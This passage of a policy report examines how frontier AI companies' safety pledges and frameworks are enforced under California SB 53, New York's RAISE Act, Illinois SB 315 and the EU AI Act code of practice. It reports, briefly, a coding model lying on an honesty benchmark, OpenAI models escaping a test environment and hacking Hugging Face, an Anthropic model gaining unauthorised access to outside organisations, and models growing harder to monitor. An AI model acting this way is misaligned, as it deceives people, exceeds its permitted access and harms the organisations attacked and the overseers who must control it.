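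The Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on an individual model, which gives Google's answer some support. Google tested the model and eventually published a report, so it kept the promise in form, but late. People using the model had no detailed account of its risks for the first month, and Google took five months to say which outsiders had tested it. To prevent such delays, the letter's signatories wanted Google to commit to a fixed timetable for reports and to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model.

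Other companies had similar lapses at around the same time:

- OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later. It said it had tested the tool rigorously beforehand.
- OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, notes that OpenAI's own reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. The promises covered only the most capable models, so OpenAI may not have broken one.
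- Meta published a model card for Llama 4 that was about as brief as Google's first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and AI safety researchers criticised it.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. xAI had signed at Seoul, so this was a clearer failure than a late or thin report.

### Companies' own rules in practice

At Seoul, the companies also promised to follow the frameworks they wrote. xAI provides the clearest test because its August 2025 framework set a numerical limit. The company said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. About a week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on MASK. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

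Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* concludes from xAI's documents that the coding model's release violated the company's policy. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, which tracks such cases, argues that the exemption makes little sense because coding models often act with little supervision, so a dishonest one could be more dangerous than a dishonest chatbot. Grok 4.1 Thinking, the next xAI model to attract the group's attention, scored 49%, just inside the limit. Critics could challenge the coding model's release because xAI had put a numerical limit in writing and published the test result.

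It is less clear whether Google kept its commitments with Gemini 3 Deep Think. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 the company released an updated Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. Google later added that it had run further tests, and that these showed it could safely release the update.

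Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week after the Deep Think update, and Google published a separate model card for it. The Midas Project inferred that the new Deep Think had been running on this model from the start. If so, the public used a frontier model for a week while Google pointed to tests of an older one. The inference is plausible but unproven, and Google may have done the testing it promised. The Midas Project has also challenged OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI defends by saying its framework was ambiguous.

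### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies more broadly. For its July 2026 index, seven outside researchers and policy experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Reviewers graded only areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas. The table gives the overall results and three of the six areas. "Existential safety" means preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

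| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

The publisher isn't neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Some indicators reflect its position. One records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company could do badly on this indicator even if it had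 kept all its promises.

Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies with open-weight models, because their customers decide which safety controls to build in. The objection is partly valid, since some safeguards work only when the developer runs the model itself. But it does not explain why Mistral has published no framework, because Meta has also released open-weight models and did publish one.

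The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Five of the nine companies answered its survey, and for the other four it is hard to tell poor safety from poor disclosure. Still, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also took the top three places in Wang and colleagues' study, which used a narrower method and had no connection with the institute's panel. Both assessments rely heavily on what companies publish, so their agreement is stronger evidence of the three companies' openness than of their safety.

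### What the pledges achieved

The clearest achievement is the publication of the frameworks. Several companies had begun publishing them before Seoul, but no US law required one at the February 2025 deadline, and California's law took effect only in January 2026. By then 12 of the 20 signatories had a framework, including companies such as G42 and Naver that had faced much less public scrutiny than OpenAI or Google. xAI released a draft of placeholders in time for the summit, which suggests that the date mattered even to a company that wasn't ready.

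Some companies would have published frameworks without the pledge, so nobody can say exactly how many it produced. Wang and colleagues make the same point about the White House commitments. They recommend that, about six months after signing, companies report what they have done for each commitment, and especially what they changed because of it. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its actions alongside its promises, but this is the company's own account.

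The pledges also gave critics specific promises to hold companies to. The parliamentarians who wrote to Google could cite one from the Seoul text, and Google then disclosed when it had shared the model with the government's testers. Without that text, Google could have treated the timing of its safety reports as an internal matter.

The companies' frameworks also shaped legislation. Gallagher argues that lawmakers in California and New York built on them because they had to work with the industry's existing approach to get anything passed. Requiring companies to publish and follow a document that most of the leading US developers already had was a much smaller step for legislators than writing their own safety rules.

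## How do US state laws make a company's own framework enforceable?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest frontier AI developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The companies still decide what to promise in their frameworks, but a state attorney general can sue a company that breaks its promises. California's SB 53 came first, taking effect in January 2026, and the other two states copied most of its structure.

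### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as companies that train such models and had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the Act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

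The Act covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. A framework therefore does not have to address bias, privacy or smaller-scale harm.

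A large developer's framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics.

| Topic the framework must address | What the company still decides |
|---|---|
| Outside standards and industry practice | Which ones to use, and how closely to follow them |
| Capability thresholds | Which abilities count as dangerous, and at what level |
| Safeguards | How strong they must be |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
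| Assessment by third parties | How much they test, and what they may see |
| Updates to the framework | What prompts an update |
| Security for unreleased model weights | Which attackers to defend against |
| Serious safety incidents | How to find them and respond |
| Internal governance | Who has authority over decisions |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models | How closely to watch the models |

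The Act sets no minimum for any of these. Suppose two companies test similar models and find that each model raises novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task by 15 percentage points. Company A's framework forbids release above 10 points, while Company B's promises only that executives will consider the result. If both companies release, A has broken the law, but B has complied as long as its executives considered the result.

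The Legislature did this deliberately. It wrote in its findings that it intended "to create more transparency" and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. The Act itself does not require due care, although other laws, such as negligence law, still apply.

The Act is just as loose about outside standards. A company must describe its approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but the Act names no standard, does not define the last phrase, and appoints nobody to decide whether a consensus exists. Companies largely form that consensus themselves, so a practice they all drop, such as a commitment to pause, stops being a benchmark. This requirement is much weaker than incorporation by reference, which gives a privately written standard legal force for everyone. However, if a company promises in its framework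 to follow a particular standard, the state can hold the company to it.

Companies can change their frameworks without approval or advance notice, and the Act does not prohibit weaker terms. They must review their frameworks at least once a year, and if they make a material change, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's policy requires earlier publication, by the day a change takes effect.

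SB 53 is stricter about reports on individual models. By the time a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must have published a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside involvement. A delay like Google's with the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably breach the Act today if the model was above the computing threshold. The Act exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company could still argue that a release was experimental, but that argument would be hard to defend for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

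The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule.

A large developer can face a penalty if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework
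- fails to report a serious incident, normally within 15 days of discovering it
- fails to comply with its own framework

Under the Act, only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is at most 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue. The Act does not define what counts as one violation, so it is unclear whether a breach lasting several months would count once or many times. It also gives no official the power to stop a release.

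The state may need evidence from inside a company to prove that it broke its framework. The Act protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and it requires companies that redact a document to keep an unredacted copy for five years.

Under SB 53, a company may be able to follow federal rules instead of California's for incident reporting, but not for the framework itself. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting requirements are at least roughly as strict as California's. A company that chooses to follow the designated federal requirements satisfies California's reporting rule, but it violates SB 53 if it breaks them. The Act does not apply where federal law preempts it, though the three main frontier AI bills in Congress in December 2026 would leave stronger state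 laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same ten topics as California's law. The states differ mostly in how they check and punish companies.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
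| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| What the framework must contain | How the company "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same topics | How it "approaches" the same topics |
| Outside standards | Company describes how it incorporates them | Same, but in detail | Same as California |
| Changes to the framework | New text and reasons within 30 days | Same | Same |
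| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who can sue for a breach | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| What federal rules can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act, in the version the state Senate passed |

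New York originally planned penalties ten times as large, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. A 2026 amendment reduced them to the present limits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A $30 million penalty for a repeated violation would have been modest for the largest developers, but 30 times the California maximum.

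New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, which might let the state challenge a framework that is too vague. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules to implement the amended law. The office may require companies to report or publish more, including sending it their frameworks. The powers the law spells out are about information, so the office probably could not use them to set, for example, a maximum acceptable score on a biological-weapons test.

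Illinois requires an annual audit, and the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that California and New York have no equivalent. The bill the Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act and any other material it reasonably needs. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material departures, and assesses its internal controls. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Latham & Watkins confirms that the signed Act kept the annual audit.

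An Illinois audit makes a company's claims about following its framework more reliable, but it doesn't make the company's promises stricter. The auditor could discover that Company A had ignored its 10-point limit. For Company B, the auditor would check whether executives had considered the test result, but would not have to judge whether releasing the model was safe.

The Senate's version also allowed federal rules to replace the whole Illinois Act, not just its incident reporting requirements. To qualify, the federal rules would have to address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways and require audits at least roughly as strict as the state's, so a federal reporting rule alone would not be enough.

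In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The three laws are consistent with that view, since all of them require companies to disclose their methods and only Illinois also requires an outside check.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

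About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity. A model at that level could remove obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level but could not rule this out, so it applied High safeguards as a precaution.

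OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. Fortune (2026) later identified them as the framework's safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", or extensive use of a model inside the company.

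OpenAI replied that it had complied. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify the meaning. It interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model has high cybersecurity capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

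The dispute is therefore over whether the framework made autonomy a condition and whether the model lacked autonomy. On the first question, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. On the second, OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

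OpenAI applied the cybersecurity safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous ability. It did not apply the misalignment safeguards, even though it could not definitively rule out autonomy either. This difference may be justified, since the model had passed the cybersecurity tests and had not shown autonomy in the substitute tests. But the framework's protection then depended on how good those substitute tests were.

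California's Department of Justice told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to announce a decision on an outsider's allegation, so the public may not learn how the state interprets the clause unless the state sues.

The same safeguard came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI models under test hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Fortune reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misalignment. In August, a group of state attorneys general warned OpenAI that they intended to act over the Hugging Face incident, not the February release.

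In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This claim should be easier to settle than the first because an investigator could check whether a document exists without measuring a model's autonomy, though they would still have to read the commitment closely.

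### Can a company break an ambiguous rule it wrote itself?

Under California's SB 53, a court could probably reject a company's interpretation of its own framework, although the law gives courts little guidance. The Act does not make the company's interpretation final. It excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, but only from the rule against misleading statements, so a company that honestly misread its framework could still face a penalty for not complying with it.

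Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would help the state. But they are reluctant to punish anyone under a rule that did not give fair warning, which would help the company. The fair-warning argument seems weaker here, because a company that writes its own rule can ask the drafters what they meant and can rewrite it before releasing a model. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally to serve its purposes, and a framework would not inform the public much if the company could decide what it meant after the event.

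The outcome might depend on internal records. If emails from before the release showed staff treating the misalignment safeguards as compulsory, OpenAI's interpretation would look like an excuse. If they showed that staff had always regarded autonomy as a condition for requiring those safeguards, the state would have a much harder case to prove.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending its framework before the release, even just to remove the safeguard. It would then have had 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made a similar point when he described SB 53's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". He thought this made the alleged violation especially embarrassing.

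Binding frameworks also give a company's lawyers a reason to promise less. If a framework covered by SB 53 included a numerical limit like xAI's on dishonesty, the company might now be sued for exceeding it. Replacing "we will not release" with "we will consider" removes most of that risk.

There is little evidence yet that enforcement has made frameworks vaguer. SaferAI's researchers found phrases such as "may consider" in most frameworks in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but it gave other reasons and had been loosening some of its promises since 2024. Showing that the law made frameworks vaguer would require comparing successive versions from several companies and finding a change that competition and difficulties with testing did not explain.

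The laws also discourage vagueness to some extent. Companies have to cover all ten topics and publish a justification for material changes, which customers, investors and journalists can read. These pressures are weaker than the threat of a penalty, and they work only if people notice what a company has removed. A state could discourage vagueness more directly by requiring specific commitments, or by setting a minimum standard that applies whatever the framework promises.

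### The case for "trust but verify"

SB 53's supporters call its approach "trust but verify". The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report for Governor Gavin Newsom that the Legislature cited in the Act. The fullest recent defence is *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues.

Singer and colleagues accept that early rules may lock in mistakes, but point out that waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to produce that evidence. The law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies then check their claims. The results can inform later laws in California and elsewhere.

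The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute offers some support for this. The Midas Project could make its allegation because OpenAI had published both a framework and a system card, and the dispute revealed that OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. A legislature that wanted to regulate autonomous models would benefit from knowing that.

SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. It does not require an audit or give an agency the right to inspect a model or see raw test results. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries that the companies write themselves. The Attorney General can bring a case against a company that has broken its framework, but someone has to discover the breach first. Illinois's audit will provide more verification.

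Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 should not be "the final chapter" and that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. They leave open how much detail frameworks should contain. New York's law gives an office general power to write rules, but SB 53 does not give any agency comparable power over the content of frameworks.

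Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations affected by the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write the report, is now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen, another of its writers, joined the Office of Emergency Services. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is now at OpenAI. Their new jobs do not make the report's argument wrong, but readers may reasonably want support for it from people with no such ties.

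### California considers setting the standards itself

By autumn 2026 Newsom wanted stricter rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that in September, amid alarm over incidents involving rogue AI, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, said in August that the law should go further.

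The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would end the companies' control over the minimum level of safety. The state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would undergo independent safety testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared the report with four outside experts, and it also recommends:

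- wider reporting of safety incidents
- independently verified procedures that let companies shut down their models
- a power for the state to have a model shut down at once in an emergency
- a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor with no human involved

If the state set a baseline, such as a limit of 10 percentage points on the laboratory test, Company B could no longer release its model merely by having its executives consider the result. A vague framework would also matter less, because the Attorney General could rely on the state's rule instead. The state would then have to choose the test and the limit, and update both as models changed.

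AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, supports combining state minimum standards with independent verification. It also welcomed a recommendation to apply the large-developer rules to any company that spends heavily on AI research. At present, a well-funded company could train a very capable model and avoid most of SB 53 if it had little revenue. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI praised the report but noted that it left the Legislature to decide who would choose and pay the independent verifiers. Both comments appear in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favourable reactions. Newsom had already signed two bills on private verifiers and auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405.

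The recommendations have no legal force, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide how far to pursue them. In September, during the campaign, neither Becerra nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to Newsom's guidelines, according to LAist's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). But in November, as governor-elect, Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly with the Legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. "The companies building this technology do not get to grade their own safety," he said. He did not specify in the statement how strict the standards should be or who would write them.

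On 1 December Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing before any new law passed, according to Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*. He said four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and compulsory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development. Newsom would prefer to pass the legislation in a special session, which would let it take effect immediately. But the new Legislature was not due to be sworn in until 7 December, so Becerra is more likely than Newsom to decide whether to call one.

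## How does the European Union use a code drafted with companies?

The European Union's AI Act puts safety duties directly on frontier AI developers, so a company can break EU law even if it has followed its own safety framework. The Act states those duties in only a few lines, and most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts wrote the code with feedback from companies and others.

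### The Act, the code and harmonised standards

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", the risk that the abilities of the most advanced models could cause widespread harm, for example to public health or security. Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires developers to evaluate these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and adequately secure the models and the hardware they run on.

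The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or how much security is adequate. In other industries, European standards bodies such as CEN-CENELEC supply those details in a harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request. The think tank interface points out that writing one can take years, whereas the code took eleven months. Article 55 lets developers rely on the code until a harmonised standard is published.

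The code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, so the authorities assume it has met the duties the standard covers. Following the code is only a way to demonstrate compliance. According to the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), following the code is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has complied with the Act.

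The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, may decide that a company's tests of a model missed an obvious danger even though the company followed the code exactly. The company can cite the code in its defence, but the AI Office can still find that it fell short of the Act. If the company had followed a harmonised standard instead, the AI Office would have to start from the assumption that it complied.

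The Commission could have imposed "common rules" instead if the code had been late or inadequate, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The Act (European Union, 2024) also lets the Commission formally approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, only confirmed that the code was an adequate voluntary tool.

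### Who wrote the code and who signed it

Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Nine of them wrote the safety chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, and Markus Anderljung, first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*. Companies had some bargaining power over the text but not the final say. Several large developers said they would not sign an earlier draft, and a voluntary code that no large developer signed would have been of little use.

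The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The safety chapter covers only the few companies with the most advanced models, so it is irrelevant to most of the 21. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

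Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews (2025) reported. Meta still has to obey the Act. ALLAI (2025) expects companies that don't sign to need independent evaluations, extensive documentation, and gap analyses that compare their practices with the legal requirements. The AI Office may measure these companies against the code anyway because, according to interface, it shows how the Commission is likely to interpret the Act.

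Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that companies that signed the code were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently, which lets them regularly discuss with their regulator what the code means. Bertuzzi also reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

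### What the safety chapter requires

Like SB 53, the chapter requires a safety framework, but it specifies in much more detail what the framework must contain and what the regulator gets to see.

| Subject | What the code fixes | What the company decides | What the AI Office can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Four compulsory risks, and a structured search for others | Which other risks count as systemic | Send information that the company must take into account |
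| Risk tiers | Tiers must be measurable and based on the model's abilities, with at least one the model has not reached | What each tier is and where it starts | Read the unredacted framework and question the tiers |
| Acceptable risk | The company may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin | How much risk is acceptable and how wide the margin is | Read the full justification and challenge it under the Act |
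| External evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | Which qualified evaluator to use | Read the evaluator's report, or the reasons for not having one |
| Serious incidents | First report due within 2 to 15 days | Whether its model was probably involved | Ask for more information |
| Changes to the framework | Notice within five business days, with reasons | What to change and when | Object after the company has approved the change |

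A company that follows the code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, such as deceiving large numbers of people to influence an election. Anthropic, which dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its own policy, has promised as a signatory to keep assessing those risks for the models the chapter covers.

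For each compulsory risk, the company defines tiers, which work much like capability thresholds, and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model.

The company must then send the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the release date, explaining its decision to release the model. The report must argue in detail that the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that argument would fail. It must also include all relevant test results, explain how the company ran the tests, and provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each test. California gets no such evidence under SB 53. The AI Office may accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the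 full report if it believes the company is acting in good faith.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does, because companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Mistral, for example, signed the code but had not published a framework by June 2026. If the chapter applies to any of Mistral's models, the AI Office should have a framework that the public has not seen.

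Both the company's own staff and an outside evaluator must test the model. The evaluator may not depend on the company financially or be under its control. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it has searched and found nobody qualified. If it found nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

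The deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than all of these except the one for critical infrastructure, and California's 15-day deadline matches the longest.

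Much of the chapter depends on the word "appropriate", which its glossary defines partly in terms of best practice. Best practice means the methods that developers of these models accept as best, so here too the industry helps set its own standard. But the chapter also requires frameworks and model evaluations to be "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. At least as written, companies could not lower that standard just by all dropping the same safeguard.

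The chapter does not require the AI Office to approve a framework or a model before release. If the office disagrees with a company, it has to use its powers under the Act.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and order companies to reduce risks. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In September, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

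The start date for these powers did not change when the EU delayed other parts of the Act. A law known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and the rules for those built into regulated products to August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office expected companies to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. This supports interface's view that the code matters even to companies that refuse it. Mätzler's law firm represents AI developers before the regulator,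 so his account is first-hand but comes from the developers' side.

Two incidents from the summer are the first serious test of the rules. In one, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. The code's five-day deadline runs from when a company learns that its model was involved, so OpenAI may still have met it.

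In October the Commission revealed that it had sent both companies requests for information. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission asked, too, about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

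On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts had questioned whether the Act extends to such research. The code's signatories accept that they should manage risks during development as well as after release. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, which helps the Commission's case against them, but a voluntary code probably cannot create a legal duty that the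 Act leaves out.

Staffing is another constraint. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before the powers took effect. That may be enough to read every framework and Model Report, but repeating the companies' tests would take far more work. Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

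### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

In both the EU and California, the company sets its own limit on risk. The two differ in how precisely the company must define that limit and whether the government can reject it.

| | EU, if the company follows the code | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the limit | Measurable tiers for the compulsory risks, with a safety margin | Whatever the company describes |
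| Reasons for the limit | A detailed justification, sent to the AI Office | None required for the level it chooses |
| If the risk is above the limit | The company must not go ahead until it has made the risk acceptable | Whatever the framework promises |
| Can the government reject the limit as too lax? | Yes, by arguing that the company has not met its duties under the Act | No |
| Most severe penalty | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, or withdrawal of the model | $1 million per violation |

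Company B's framework would not satisfy the EU code because it contains no measurable tier and no test of whether the risk is acceptable. The company promised only that executives would consider the 15-point rise in novices' success at the laboratory task.

Company B could fix this by setting a limit of 20 points. It would then have to explain to the AI Office why helping novices that much is acceptable, and why a five-point gap is a wide enough margin when its tests may have understated the model's abilities. The AI Office could disagree and order the company to do more. But neither the Act nor the code sets a maximum, so if the company appealed, the AI Office would have to persuade a court that 20 was too high.

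The EU's possible penalties are also much larger than California's. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. A company might risk California's fine to avoid delaying a valuable model, but would be much less likely to risk the EU's.

The EU code could also make California's law stricter in practice. METR (2025) has published a sample safety framework based mainly on the code's safety chapter, and a company could use one such document in both the EU and California. If the company published that document as its framework under SB 53, California's Attorney General could sue the company for exceeding a limit it had written to satisfy the EU. A cautious legal team might therefore send the detailed version to the AI Office and publish a vaguer one in California.

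## What has the US federal government left to the companies?

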